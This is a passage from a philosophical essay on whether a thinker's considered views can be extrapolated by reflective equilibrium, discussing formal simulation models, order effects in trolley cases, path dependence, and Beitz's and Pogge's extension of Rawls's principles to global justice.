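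Freivogel next compared different starting points under the same arguments. In 2,444 pairs, each starting point led to exactly one full equilibrium, and in 648 of these pairs, about 27 per cent, the two equilibria were the same. These figures concern disagreement between people, but they also matter to an extrapolator, because misreading a thinker's record in effect changes the starting point and so may change the endpoint. However, more similar starting points tended to lead to more similar endpoints, so one misread sentence will usually have a limited effect.

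In a further test, he took 30 sets of arguments and tried all 2,186 possible starting points for each. In the median case, 870 of these reached a full equilibrium, and they led to only 22 different equilibria. Most initial positions therefore don't survive reflection as the model represents it. But in all 30 cases, every sentence and every negation appeared in some full equilibrium, so someone could end up holding any of them.

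Critics of reflective equilibrium worry that it can justify anything. The simulations give little support to that worry for a single thinker. Only 8 of 30,879 single starting points had endpoints that together covered every sentence and its negation, so even when a thinker has several endpoints, there are almost always some answers that none of them include.

These results depend on the weights, which Freivogel chose by searching for values at which the procedure often reaches full equilibria. When he raised systematicity to 0.55 and lowered account to 0.35, the number of different endpoints per set of arguments fell from 22 to 16. With systematicity at 0.10 and faithfulness at 0.44, it rose to 55. He counts it in favor of reflective equilibrium that systematicity makes people's views converge. This convergence is less desirable when extrapolating one thinker's view, because systematicity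 produces it by overriding the differences between people's starting points, and those differences are most of what makes a view Thomson's rather than someone else's.

### Choices that change the answer

Someone has to choose the pool of sentences as well as the weights, and that choice can also change the result. With the second set of trolley weights, the position that keeps s2 scored 0.980 and the position with s4 scored 0.975. Suppose we add a fifth sentence to the pool, about tax policy, on which the thinker has no view and which no argument connects to the others. Rejecting s2 is now one departure in five instead of one in four, so it reduces faithfulness by less. The position with s4 therefore rises to 0.984, above the position that keeps s2, which stays at 0.980.

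A sentence about tax has changed which position is better. In this case the procedure would still stop at the lower-scoring position, because it starts from the thinker's judgments and can't change both sides at once. With three such idle sentences, the procedure would go to s4 too. In this model, deciding where a subject ends, which is the first step in collecting the record, can therefore settle whether the bystander may turn the trolley.

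The shape of G has a similar effect. Beisbart and colleagues explain why they want small misfits to matter little and large ones a lot, but Freivogel and Cacean say in their *Introduction* that the choice of a square is not motivated, and they also tested the simpler function G(x) = 1 − x. With that function, keeping s2 scores higher once faithfulness has more than twice the weight of systematicity, rather than more than four times. At weights of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, s4 scores higher with the original function (0.981 to 0.975), and keeping s2 scores higher with the simpler one (0.95 to 0.925). Thomson's papers probably contain nothing that bears on which function is right.

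The model ignores how firmly the thinker holds each commitment. Beisbart and colleagues say that a realistic application would let some commitments count for more than others, and that they left this out to keep the model simple. Suppose we count the loss of s2 twice in faithfulness because Thomson wrote that there was "no doubt" about it. The two positions in the table then tie when faithfulness and systematicity have equal weight, which makes s2 much easier to keep. The published model is therefore not neutral about the firmness rule, since it treats all commitments as equally firm.

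The model also rules out one of the three minimal repairs from the start. The argument from s4 to the negation of s2 relies on the assumption that turning the trolley is killing, and the model's arguments can't change. To make this assumption revisable, we have to move it into the pool as a fifth commitment, so that s4 contradicts s2 only in combination with it. A thinker who keeps s4 can then give up either s2 or the assumption. In both cases her theory has two principles that settle all five sentences, and she contradicts one initial commitment, so the two repairs tie whatever the weights. Thomson's 1985 statement that turning the trolley is plainly killing breaks the tie, but we get this from reading her papers, not from the formulas.

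### Larger and different models

Seven sentences are very few. Freivogel and Cacean point out in their *Summary* that Rechnitzer's reconstruction of Thomson's 2008 paper contains 25. The thinker can accept, reject or ignore each one, so revising her commitments once would require comparing 3²⁵ possibilities, or roughly 850 billion. The full procedure therefore can't yet handle even a single philosophy article about one problem.

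They also tested versions in which the thinker considers changing only one sentence at a time. These versions are more realistic and make larger pools manageable, but as the pool grows, they more often stop at a position that is not the best. In all, they ran 576,000 set-ups with pools of six to nine sentences and found no version that was best in every respect. They warn that their results don't allow conclusions about larger pools.

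They also found that, with the simpler function G(x) = 1 − x, the best positions depend on whether account or faithfulness has the larger weight. If account does, the best positions always have a theory that fits the commitments perfectly. If faithfulness does, the thinker in the best positions never gives up an initial commitment, even when her initial commitments contradict one another. This matters a good deal to an extrapolator, because when the two weights are nearly equal, a small change in them can determine whether the thinker resolves her contradictions or keeps them.

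Other researchers have used the model for other purposes or replaced it. Lohse (2023), in *Overlapping consensus in pluralist societies*, used a version with piecemeal revision to ask when citizens with different moral doctrines would each arrive at the same conception of justice. Brun and colleagues summarise his results as showing that agreement becomes more likely when more of the doctrines imply that conception. So an extrapolator who overlooks an argument may get a different endpoint even if he has every commitment right.

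In *Probabilifying reflective equilibrium* (2024), Dellsén does not use the three weights. On his account, a person is in reflective equilibrium when her degrees of belief obey the laws of probability and she accepts the claims that follow from the comprehensive theory those degrees of belief best support. This makes firmness central, whereas Beisbart and colleagues do not. But the account describes only the final state, not how to reach it. It also requires a degree of belief for every relevant claim, and Thomson never said whether she was 90 or 70 per cent sure of s2.

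### Fitting the weights to a thinker

If the weights affect the result so much, it would help to get them from the thinker. Beisbart and colleagues consider three possibilities: reflective equilibrium itself may require particular weights, the weights may depend on the topic, or each person may set her own. In the last case, they remark, we could take "a third-person perspective" and fit the weights to a change of mind that has already happened. They also note that a method that accepts any weights gives little advice and may look arbitrary.

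The drawback concerns people who want guidance about what to believe. An extrapolator wants to describe how one particular person revises her views, so he can put the remark to use. He would find the weights at which the model reproduces the revisions she made, then apply those weights to questions she never settled. This is a numerical version of the rule of following the thinker's habits. Anyone can try it with *Rethon*, re-models' free Python package for running the model.

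One revision tells us little about the weights. Suppose a thinker who started with s1, s2 and s3 considered s4, rejected it and kept her judgments. If the four sentences were all she had to consider, the model reproduces her decision whenever account has more than two and a half times the weight of systematicity, because the three judgments then outscore s4 at the first step and no later step replaces them. The weight of faithfulness makes no difference. Weights of 0.52, 0.08 and 0.40 fit, and so do 0.70, 0.10 and 0.20. With the second set, the position with s4 has the higher score, but she never reaches that position. Weights that fit equally well may give different results for the next conflict. Several revisions would narrow the range, but few writers leave that many on record.

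Thomson's own record is even harder to fit, because she permitted the turn in 1985 and forbade it in 2008, and with this pool no single set of weights gives both results, except by an exact tie at the first step. But the pool is wrong for both dates, so this doesn't show that she came to care more about systematicity. In 1985 she had her own principle about redirecting burdens. If it yielded all three judgments, it would have scored a perfect 1 at any weights, and we could infer nothing about her weights from her keeping s2.

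By 2008 she had also reached two new verdicts, that a bystander who would have died for the five may not turn the trolley and that one who wouldn't may not either. Both follow from s4, and together they contradict s2. If we add them to her initial commitments, keeping s2 consistently requires giving up one of these verdicts, while keeping s4 requires giving up only s2. Faithfulness no longer favors s2, and s4 ranks higher whatever the weights.

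Once the pool contains what Thomson was actually thinking about, the model can fit her views at both dates with the same weights or with different ones. An extrapolator can therefore explain her reversal by a change in her standards or by a change in the cases she had considered. Rechnitzer's reconstruction, which follows Thomson's argument from case to case, supports the second explanation. If that explanation is right, an extrapolator in 1990 could have fitted the weights perfectly and still expected her to keep s2, because the verdicts that led her to reject it were not yet in the pool.

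## Why one thinker can have several endpoints

An extrapolator who in 1990 expected Thomson to keep saying that the bystander may turn the trolley (s2) could explain in two ways why he didn't foresee her reversal. He could say that there was already a fact about what she would accept on reflection, but he lacked the evidence to find it. Or he could say that nothing about her had yet settled the question, so there was no fact to find. Reading more of her papers or asking her more questions could have revealed the answer only if the first explanation is right.

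### Ignorance and indeterminacy

Two endpoints are equally defensible when no standard the extrapolator may use ranks one above the other. He may use standards the thinker accepted and those that come with the task, such as consistency and fidelity to the record, but not his own opinion about trolleys. If he prefers the endpoint that contains s2 because he thinks turning the trolley is fine, he is presenting his own ethical view as hers.

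Endpoints can look equally defensible when they aren't. Suppose he means to keep whichever commitment she held more firmly, but he can't tell from her papers whether that was s2 or s4 (the principle that one must let five die if saving them requires killing one). Then a letter turns up in which she calls s4 a passing thought. His standard ranked the endpoints all along, but he lacked a fact he needed to apply it.

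Now suppose that she had never compared the two commitments, and that her decision would depend on which of two colleagues she talked to first. This is a case of indeterminacy, because even if we knew everything about her in 1990, we could say only that she would keep s2 after one conversation and drop it after the other. Someone who knew both colleagues' travel plans might predict which conversation would happen, but those plans are not part of her view. Thomson's luck in having a graduate student who argued her out of s2 is not part of her view either.

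We can distinguish ignorance from indeterminacy by imagining that we knew everything about the thinker as she was at the starting date. If this would settle which endpoint is hers, the extrapolator is ignorant, and if it would still leave several, her endpoint is indeterminate. Nobody can carry out this test, but it explains why a single probability can mislead. A forecaster may be 60 per cent confident that she would keep s2. If he is unsure because some of her letters are missing, he should expect reading them to move his estimate toward 0 or 100. But if she would keep s2 after 60 per cent of the conversations she might have had, learning more about her would only confirm his estimate.

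### Six sources of divergence

A small example shows the main reasons one thinker can have several endpoints. A teacher believes that late essays should lose marks, that illness excuses lateness, that a family crisis also excuses it, and that a fair rule can have only one exception. These beliefs conflict, so she has to give up at least one of them.

If she cares equally about the two excuses and won't abandon the limit on exceptions, she must drop one excuse, and nothing in her position determines which. The earlier example about pay had the same kind of tie, so the program chose at random between rewarding hours and rewarding output. In a real person, though, what looks like a tie may be a small difference in firmness that the extrapolator has missed.

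The outcome also depends on how she weighs a simple rule against the judgments she started from. Depending on that weighting, she might drop the limit and keep both excuses. If she has always put simplicity first, the extrapolator may be able to find that out. But if she is strict in September and lenient by June, neither weighting is more hers than the other.

The order in which she meets cases can also change where she ends up. Suppose the first student to claim a family crisis turns out to have made it up. She decides that crises are too easy to fake and excuses only illness. If an honest student had come first, she might have accepted the excuse and treated the later liar as an exception.

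The endpoint also depends on which period of her life we start from. As a new teacher she excused almost everybody, and after twenty years of appeals she excuses almost nobody. The question "What would she accept?" is incomplete without a date, so the extrapolator can remove this ambiguity by naming one. Her later strictness may come more from tiredness than from thought, so the latest date isn't necessarily the best choice, even though she has considered the most by then.

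Her endpoint also depends on which principles she considers. Perhaps nobody has suggested giving every student three late days a year to use for any reason. This rule needs no exceptions and would cover many illnesses and crises. If she thinks of it, she may not need to choose between the excuses, just as a principle that rewarded both hours and output would have removed the tie about pay.

Finally, new information can change the result. She might learn that students who expect a penalty often hand in nothing. In ethics, the information may be about the judgments themselves, as with Greene's evidence about the footbridge. McPherson, in *The methodological irrelevance of reflective equilibrium*, thinks Greene's argument against deontological judgments fails, but that anyone seeking wide reflective equilibrium must still consider it, because an argument can be reasonable without being sound.

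### How order alone can change the result

The order of cases can change the result even when the thinker's firm verdicts, her standards and her starting point all stay the same. We can see how by adapting the model of Baumgaertner and Lassiter. They represent a case as a row of yes-or-no answers. A principle consists of a central case and a tolerance, which limits how many answers may differ before a case no longer falls under the principle. For the trolley, we can ask four questions about any act that saves five people and kills one:

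1. Does the agent divert a threat that already exists?
2. Does the agent avoid touching the victim?
3. Would the rescue still work if the victim weren't there?
4. Is the agent in charge of the trolley?

For the bystander at the switch, the answers are yes, yes, yes and no. Suppose a thinker takes this as her central case and permits any act that differs from it in at most one answer. Her principle forbids the shove from the footbridge because all four answers there are no, so three of them differ.

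She then meets two new cases. In *Steam*, the driver can stop the trolley only by venting steam that will kill a woman beside the track (no, yes, yes, yes). The thinker is sure he may do this. In *Loop*, the driver can steer onto the looped side track described earlier, where the trolley will stop only because it hits a man (yes, yes, no, yes). She has no immediate verdict on *Loop*. Each case differs from her central case in two answers, so her principle forbids the driver's action in both.

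In the model, a thinker with no verdict of her own adopts the one her principle gives, and that verdict then stands. If one of her own verdicts contradicts the principle, she may change the central case, but only as much as necessary and without overturning anything already settled. Suppose she also regards the questions near the top of the list as more important, and so prefers to change an answer near the bottom.

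If *Steam* comes first, she can accommodate it by changing either the first answer or the fourth, and she changes the fourth. Her central case is now a driver who diverts the trolley. *Loop* differs from that case in only one answer, so she permits it.

If she considers *Loop* first, her principle forbids it and she agrees. When she gets to *Steam*, she can't change the fourth answer without permitting *Loop*, so she has to change the first instead. Her central case then becomes one in which a bystander creates a new threat.

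| | *Steam* first | *Loop* first |
|---|---|---|
| Final central case | A driver who diverts the trolley | A bystander who creates a new threat |
| Bystander at the switch | Permitted | Permitted |
| *Steam* | Permitted | Permitted |
| *Loop* | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Shove from the footbridge | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Both positions are consistent and include every verdict she was sure of. But four questions allow 16 cases, and the two positions disagree about six of them.

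One could object that she shouldn't have treated *Loop* as settled when she had only derived the verdict from a principle she was about to change. If she had reopened it after *Steam*, she could have changed the fourth answer and reached the same endpoint in either order. Baumgaertner and Lassiter don't let their agents reopen verdicts because they wanted to guarantee that every agent reaches equilibrium. The example therefore exaggerates the effect of order on someone who keeps revisiting old cases. But people do treat derived verdicts as settled, especially after publishing them.

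She had other ways to deal with *Steam*. She could have given up her verdict about it. If she hadn't yet ruled on *Loop*, she could have raised the tolerance to two differences, which would have permitted both cases. Or she could have postponed deciding, but the model eventually drops a thinker's own verdict on a postponed case and applies whatever principle she then holds. Baumgaertner and Lassiter call such moments choice points, and the general method doesn't rule out any of these responses.

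### The argument from path dependence

McPherson argues that the same thing probably happens in real reflection, on a much larger scale. A process is path-dependent if its result depends on the route taken as well as on the starting point and the materials. McPherson challenges the idea that there is a set of principles that a given person would accept in wide reflective equilibrium. To reach that state, she would have to consider all the theories and arguments it requires, and she could do so in vastly many orders. If the order substantially affects what she ends up believing, there may be no determinate fact about what she would believe in wide equilibrium, only facts about what she would believe if she reached it by a particular route.

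McPherson thinks the problem is especially serious for Rawls, whose account relies on a person's dispositions, that is, on how their views would in fact develop given the relevant arguments. People's actual responses to moral cases seem to vary with the order in which they consider them. McPherson finds it very plausible that different sequences would not even lead to a cluster of similar theories.

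In support, he cites Daniel Bonevac's 2004 paper *Reflection Without Equilibrium*, which discusses formal models of updating. McPherson says that in such models, procedures that avoid path dependence typically have other objectionable features. The earlier repairs of the trolley conflict illustrate the trade-off. A thinker who always accepts the newest sentence will keep s2 if she hears it last, and s4 if she hears that last. If she waits until she has heard everything and keeps only what no minimal repair removes, the order makes no difference, but she has no view on either. She could instead rank all her possible commitments in advance and apply the ranking to everything she has heard so far. The order would again make no difference, but a new case could not change how firmly she holds her other commitments, and we usually consider new cases partly because they can.

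The argument convincingly shows that a unique endpoint isn't guaranteed, but it is less convincing about how much the endpoints differ. Order might affect a thinker's first reactions and then matter less as she considers more cases. Baumgaertner and Lassiter ask whether an early difference in handling a conflict will eventually disappear, and the informal description of the method doesn't answer their question.

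McPherson also makes a point that suggests a reply to his own argument. He notes that wide reflective equilibrium covers disputes about method, because arguments about method can be reasonable too. A thinker who has heard every reasonable argument has therefore heard about order effects. She could consider pairs of cases in both orders and distrust any verdict that changes. This would probably remove some path dependence, but she would still have to decide what to replace those verdicts with, and that decision may depend on what else she has considered by then.

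If several endpoints remain after all this, each would be stable, and no further argument would move the thinker from one to another. A person in wide equilibrium has already considered every reasonable argument, so, as McPherson notes, nobody could dislodge her view simply by presenting one. Ordinary equilibria are less secure because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says, we may have to modify them as new elements arise in our thinking. An extrapolator who finds two endpoints after considering a dozen cases may therefore have found only views that further reflection could change.

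### Convergence within one person and between people

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath's 2010 paper *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* distinguishes convergence within one person from convergence between people. As Baumgaertner and Lassiter explain it, the first concerns whether the method leads a particular person to a unique equilibrium, and the second whether it leads different people to the same one. Kelly and McGrath argued that different people can't converge unless each person does, but that convergence within each person isn't enough, since people may start from different places. Disagreement that comes from different starting points doesn't show that anyone has more than one endpoint.

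Baumgaertner and Lassiter argue that people can diverge even if they start from the same place. In their example, Tweedledum and Tweedledee have considered the same cases and agreed about everything. Then they meet a case in which intuition and principle conflict. Tweedledee ignores the intuition, and Tweedledum changes the principle. Both have applied the method correctly, but they may never agree again.

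Since the two start out alike in every relevant way, we can also treat them as two possible futures of one person. If Tweedledum and Tweedledee can end up in different places, so could Thomson, depending on how she handled her first conflict. The argument about groups therefore also applies to individuals, provided that nothing in the person's makeup determines the choice. If she would always change the principle, only Tweedledum's future is open to her, and the extrapolator has to discover this.

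The simulations give this point only limited support. Agents could share a starting principle, a set of intuitions, an order of cases and a strategy for handling conflicts, and Baumgaertner and Lassiter found that even extensive sharing didn't always prevent divergence. But some of the divergence came from chance. An agent might choose at random between two equally small changes to its principle, whereas a human thinker may have a reason that the model leaves out. The model also allows many endpoints. With only five yes-or-no questions, there are 128 possible principles, even excluding those that accept or reject everything.

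"Convergence within one person" can mean that a thinker reaches some equilibrium, or that she would reach the same one whichever route she took. The model guarantees only that she reaches some equilibrium. Anyone who claims to know what she would accept after reflection needs the stronger kind of convergence, unless they specify her route.

### The parallel problem about a person's good

Full-information accounts of well-being face a similar difficulty. They hold that what is good for you is roughly what you would want for yourself if you were fully informed, including about what the lives open to you would be like. David Velleman, David Sobel and Connie Rosati criticized these accounts in the late 1980s and the 1990s on grounds that also apply to extrapolation.

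Velleman objects that the same facts can be conveyed vividly in different ways, such as by a story or a diagram, and that each may produce different desires. Requiring a person to be fully informed doesn't determine which presentation should count. An extrapolator faces the same problem when he imagines telling a thinker about a policy's victims. She might react differently to a table of deaths than to a film about one family, even if both were accurate.

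Sobel argued that if you have to live a life to know what it is like, you can't experience every possible life from a neutral position, because each one affects how you experience the next. Someone who has spent ten years in a monastery will experience a noisy city differently from someone who has only lived in one. Rosati added that the preferences of a person changed enough to take in all this information might no longer have authority over yours.

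Their objections go beyond the order of arguments. In the trolley example, the order of arguments changed which principle the thinker accepted, but we could still regard her as the same judge throughout, whereas experiences can change the judge herself. Suppose we ask what a young officer would think about conscription if she had lived through both combat and a long peace. If combat came first, she might value peace above everything, and if it came last, she might have become used to death. We would then have two experienced women who disagree, and it's unclear why either should speak for the officer we started with.

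How serious this is depends on how much reflection the extrapolator imagines. He needs to imagine only modest changes in Thomson to work out what she would accept after hearing a few more trolley cases, but he has to imagine somebody very unlike her to work out what she would think if she fully understood every kind of human life. If he keeps the changes modest, he can more easily say that the result is still her view, but she remains ignorant of things that might have changed it.

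### Experiments on order and counterexamples

McPherson cites two studies of whether order affects real people's moral judgments, one by Lewis Petrinovich and Patricia O'Neill in 1996 and one by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman in 2012. Both found that people evaluate certain thought experiments differently depending on which one they consider first.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave hypothetical cases in different orders to professional philosophers, other academics, and people outside universities. The cases involved the doctrine of double effect (which distinguishes harm intended as a means from harm foreseen as a side effect), the difference between acts and omissions, and moral luck. The order effects were similar in size in all three groups. The order also influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

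The result about principles matters more to an extrapolator. If a philosopher's support for a principle depends partly on which cases she has just considered, a statement like s4 may reflect the order of examples in one seminar. The extrapolator then has less reason to assume that her principles stay steady while her verdicts fluctuate, and so less reason to hold the principles fixed.

In their 2015 study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider variants of the case or other ways of describing it. Neither this reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. It also made no difference whether participants regarded themselves as having had a stable opinion before the experiment. An extrapolator therefore can't assume that a thinker is immune because she is an expert or says her mind is made up.

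These results still don't show that a thinker has several endpoints. A brief pause during a survey is very different from twenty years of work on a problem. The results also come from comparing groups who saw the cases in different orders, so they show an average effect, not what any particular philosopher would have said in the other order. Some of the effect may also be reasonable. A person who considers the footbridge first may notice that turning the trolley also kills somebody, and so judge the switch more harshly. But if this were the whole explanation, the order should stop mattering once she has thought about both cases and had a chance to revise both answers.

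Zachary Horne, Derek Powell and John Hummel (2015) tested whether a single counterexample can change a general moral belief. In two experiments, people who largely endorsed a utilitarian principle considered a dilemma in which the vast majority judge that one shouldn't maximize utility. The participants' verdicts contradicted the principle. They endorsed it less strongly afterwards, and still did several hours later.

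This suggests that the choice of cases affects which principles a person holds, even if she sees only one case. If an extrapolator tests a thinker's principle against a striking counterexample, the imagined thinker may hold different principles from one who never considered it. But this doesn't show that principles generally yield to cases. The researchers chose a dilemma about which nearly everybody agrees, and many of the conflicts an extrapolator faces are less one-sided. Endorsing a principle less strongly also isn't the same as abandoning it, and several hours is a short time compared with how long people can hold moral beliefs.

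### Would further constraints leave one endpoint?

Someone might object that the method is incomplete, and that only one endpoint would remain if we added enough requirements about where reflection may start and how it may proceed. David Lewis suggested one such requirement in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. He said that we haven't reached a real equilibrium if our official theories disagree with what we can't help thinking outside the philosophy room. This might exclude an endpoint at which a thinker's official theory condemns turning the trolley but she can't help approving of it in everyday life.

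McPherson considers a more ambitious version, which replaces a person's actual dispositions with normative requirements. The person must start from judgments that it is reasonable to start from, and revise them in reasonable ways. McPherson objects that almost everyone who thinks moral inquiry can succeed would accept these requirements. The disputes are about which starting points and revisions are reasonable, and the requirements don't settle them.

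Making the requirements more specific creates another problem for an extrapolator. McPherson imagines a woman called Hapless, who believes that suffering doesn't matter if it will happen on a future Tuesday. She is as confident of this as of anything else, and arguments that it is arbitrary don't persuade her. A rule that excludes arbitrary distinctions would remove the belief. That may be the right result if we want to know about suffering, but if we want to know what Hapless would accept, the rule has removed one of her firmest convictions on grounds she rejects.

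A constraint helps when the thinker accepts it or would recognise it as an improvement. In the example with *Steam* and *Loop*, we could require that a verdict borrowed from a principle never prevent a later change to that principle. Both orders would then lead to the endpoint that permits *Loop*. Many thinkers would welcome this requirement, and for them there only seemed to be several endpoints because the procedure was careless.

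But we can't assume that everyone would accept even the most ordinary constraints. McPherson also imagines a thinker called Hopeless, who trusts his moral judgments most when they are unstable and he is likely to be biased. Some people are sure that reflection will lead them astray and should be avoided. If we impose standard methods on such a person, we may get a single endpoint that he would never have reached or wanted.

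Even the constraints a thinker accepts may leave more than one endpoint. The two positions in the pay example score the same on every standard in the model. An extrapolator could invent another standard to break the tie, but he would need evidence that the thinker accepts it.

### Would the moral truth select one?

If there is a truth about whether the bystander may turn the trolley, two endpoints that disagree about it can't both be right. A person reflecting on her own behalf wants the correct endpoint, so she can take the fact that she might have reached a different one as a sign that she may be mistaken and a reason to keep looking.

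This doesn't help the extrapolator unless the truth would also influence what the thinker accepts. McPherson gives reasons to doubt that it always would. People who commit the gambler's fallacy, for example by thinking that a fair coin is due to land heads after a run of tails, may still endorse it after hearing a compelling argument against it. He recalls that as a teenager he didn't believe a friend's correct explanation of the Monty Hall problem and lost a little money betting against it. A sound argument about killing can likewise fail to persuade an intelligent listener.

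He also describes two ways Hapless's moral views might change. She could carefully make her judgments more informed and coherent by her own lights. Or she could move, for no reason that makes sense to her beforehand, to views that the rest of us recognise as more reasonable. Looking ahead, she would see the first change as an improvement and the second as an alarming conversion. Although the second would bring her closer to the truth, the first is a much better candidate for what she would accept after reflection.

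Even if a thinker wants to believe whatever is true, that desire isn't a good reason to attribute the true view to her. Nearly every serious thinker has the same desire, so this reasoning would attribute the same position to all of them. Thomson and Singer, for example, would agree about the footbridge. The extrapolator would also need to know the truth about trolley cases before he could say what Thomson thought of them, and reading her work would be unnecessary.

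Moral truth can legitimately inform an extrapolation in one way. If there is evidence that the thinker reliably recognised good arguments, the quality of an argument is some evidence that it would have persuaded her. But the extrapolator has to judge that quality himself, and he may overrate arguments he already finds convincing.

### Is plurality harmless?

A third response is to accept that there are several endpoints but deny that this matters much, because having several endpoints is very different from being able to reach any view at all. In simulations of the formal model, the endpoints reached from a single starting point hardly ever covered every possible answer between them. In the example with *Steam* and *Loop*, the two endpoints agree about ten of the 16 cases, including the switch and the footbridge.

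Defenders of reflective equilibrium as a method of justification can be fairly comfortable with several endpoints, since they can say that two people, or one person on two occasions, may be justified in holding different views. They have more reason to worry about where people start. McPherson, citing Kelly and McGrath, objects that the method can accept monstrous judgments as starting points if a person holds them confidently and stably. This objection would apply even if everyone had exactly one endpoint.

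An extrapolator has the opposite priorities. It is no flaw in his work if a monstrous thinker has a monstrous endpoint, since an accurate extrapolation of a slaveholder's view may well be repugnant. But plurality can leave him unable to answer the question he was asked. If the question is whether the thinker would permit *Loop*, it doesn't help much to know that all her endpoints forbid the shove.

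This response is still the most useful of the three to him because he can apply it one question at a time. To say what the thinker would accept about the footbridge, he needs only good reason to think that every endpoint she could defensibly reach includes the same verdict on it, even if those endpoints differ on other questions. Finding two endpoints that agree isn't enough, since a route he hasn't tried might lead to a third that disagrees. His conclusion is better supported if the verdict stays the same when he varies the order of cases, the candidate principles and the weight given to each standard.

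## Interpreters who set a principle against its author's own judgment

Many interpreters hold fixed a single principle that an author endorsed and argue that the author applied it wrongly. This is a version of the rule that we should keep the principle when it conflicts with a judgment, but here the rejected judgment is the author's own view of what the principle covers. Philosophers have argued this way about Rawls, and lawyers about the American Constitution.

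### Extending Rawls's principles across borders

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls defended two principles for a single society. One guarantees equal basic liberties, and the other includes the difference principle, which permits economic inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off as much as possible. Rawls argued that people would choose both principles in the original position, where they don't know their own place in society. For relations between countries, he imagined a second original position and expected it to produce the familiar rules of international law, such as non-intervention and the keeping of treaties. None of these rules requires rich countries to share with poor ones.

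Beitz (1979), in *Political Theory and International Relations*, argued that Rawls's own reasoning leads much further. In outline, the argument runs:

1. Principles of distributive justice apply wherever social activity produces benefits and burdens that wouldn't otherwise exist.
2. International trade, investment and economic institutions produce such benefits and burdens.
3. So national borders don't mark the limits of what the principles should govern, and people in the original position shouldn't know their nationality.
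4. Hiding their nationality gives them no reason to choose different principles.
5. So the difference principle applies to the whole world.

Rawls had assumed that societies are more or less self-sufficient, which conflicts with the second premise. Beitz could therefore present his conclusion as correcting a factual error, much as DNA testing changed what the rule against double jeopardy implied. He added that even self-sufficient countries would have some claims on each other. Representatives who didn't know whether their own country had oil or gold would agree to redistribute some of the benefits of natural resources, since nobody deserves the minerals their country happens to have.

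The first premise, however, isn't quite Rawls's. He had called society "a cooperative venture for mutual advantage", and Beitz broadened this because it fits some unjust societies badly. The slaves of an ancient Greek city didn't cooperate willingly and may have gained nothing, but we can still call their treatment unjust. That is a good reason to amend Rawls's wording, but an extrapolator has to ask whether Rawls would have accepted the change.

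The philosopher Thomas Pogge reached a similar conclusion in his 1989 book *Realizing Rawls*. His 1994 paper *An Egalitarian Law of Peoples* compares nationality with sex, skin color and the wealth of one's parents. Pogge argues that it hardly matters whether someone is born in Kansas or Iowa, but it matters a great deal whether she is born a Mexican or an American citizen, and she has done nothing to deserve either citizenship. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice*, many commentators have found Rawls inconsistent on this point. They argue that if the difference principle condemns an inequality within a country, he should condemn the same inequality between countries.

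Pogge also found that Rawls described the second meeting in two ways on a single page. In one sentence the participants are persons who don't know their place in their own society, and in another they represent states that want to preserve their just institutions. Pogge argued that these descriptions are incompatible and that neither yields the traditional rules Rawls wanted. An interpreter who holds fixed what Rawls said about the meeting therefore has to choose one of the two descriptions.

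### Rawls's answer

Rawls returned to the subject in a 1993 lecture, *The Law of Peoples*, and in a 1999 book with the same title. He settled the ambiguity by making the participants representatives of peoples. On Pogge's reading, each people has only one fundamental interest, that its domestic institutions satisfy its own conception of justice. *"Assisting" the global poor* (Pogge 2004) reports that the 1999 list of principles adds a duty to assist peoples whose circumstances prevent them from having a just or decent regime. But this duty ends when the people can sustain such a regime, whereas a global difference principle would have no such stopping point.

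Rawls gave several reasons for stopping there:

- Borders may be historically arbitrary and still do useful work, for example by making somebody responsible for looking after a territory.
- A society's prosperity depends mainly on its political culture and traditions.
- Some nonliberal societies deserve toleration, and a global difference principle would demand too much of them.
- Peoples who make different choices about development should live with the results.

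Rawls illustrated the last point with two countries that start out equally rich. One industrialises and saves, while the other prefers a more leisurely, pastoral life, and after some decades the first is much richer. According to Drew's summary of the passage, Rawls found it unacceptable to keep taxing the first country to fund the second for as long as a gap remained.

Both critics had replies. Drew reports Beitz's objection that the example relies on a false analogy between peoples and individuals. A child born in the pastoral country, for instance, is poorer because of a policy she didn't choose. Pogge answered the claim about political culture by arguing that global economic institutions play a major part in keeping poor countries poor. In *Rawls on International Justice* (2001), he also asks why moral arguments that fail against the difference principle at home should succeed against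 it abroad. Thrifty and easygoing families within one country also leave their children with unequal prospects, and Rawls doesn't exempt those inequalities from the principle.

Pogge gives a more precise reply in his 1994 paper, where he accepts Rawls's meeting of peoples for the sake of argument. He proposes a tax on the extraction of natural resources, worth at most one per cent of world product, with the proceeds going to the global poor. Suppose each representative thinks her people cares slightly about its standard of living, though much less than about domestic justice. She doesn't know whether her people is rich or poor, and extra income does more good to the poor, so she has reason to accept the tax. A weaker interest in wealth wouldn't change her choice, because she would care less about both the possible gain and the possible loss. To avoid this result, Rawls has to stipulate that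 peoples have no interest in wealth beyond what just institutions require. Pogge thinks this conflicts with Rawls's domestic theory, in which just institutions matter because of what they do for individual people.

### Whether the extrapolation was wrong about Rawls

Beitz called his main argument hypothetical. He claimed that anyone who finds Rawls's theory plausible should extend it, given the facts about the world economy. That can be true even though Rawls knew Beitz's and Pogge's proposals and rejected them. His rejection would have proved Beitz and Pogge wrong if they had been predicting what he would say. To turn Beitz's claim into one about Rawls, we have to add that Rawls would rather extend his theory than restrict it.

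Whether he departed from his own principle depends on which principle he held. If he believed that accidents of birth should never determine people's prospects without a special justification, he needed one for nationality, and his critics can say that the ones he gave were weak. But he had written in 1971 that his two principles covered only "a special case of the problem of justice" and might not suit relations between states, so he didn't invent the restriction later to escape an objection. If he held the restricted principle, he kept it and denied that it covered the international case, like someone who keeps s4 (one must let five die if saving them requires killing one) and denies that turning the trolley is killing.

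His grounds for the restriction did change, from the self-sufficiency of societies in 1971 to toleration and the standing of peoples by the 1990s. Beitz (2000), in *Rawls's Law of Peoples*, argues that Rawls differs from cosmopolitans mainly in tending to treat societies as moral agents with their own interests and long-term responsibilities. Someone who keeps a conclusion after losing the original reason for it may have been more committed to the conclusion than to the reason, or may have kept it out of habit. Rawls's writings don't show which was true of him.

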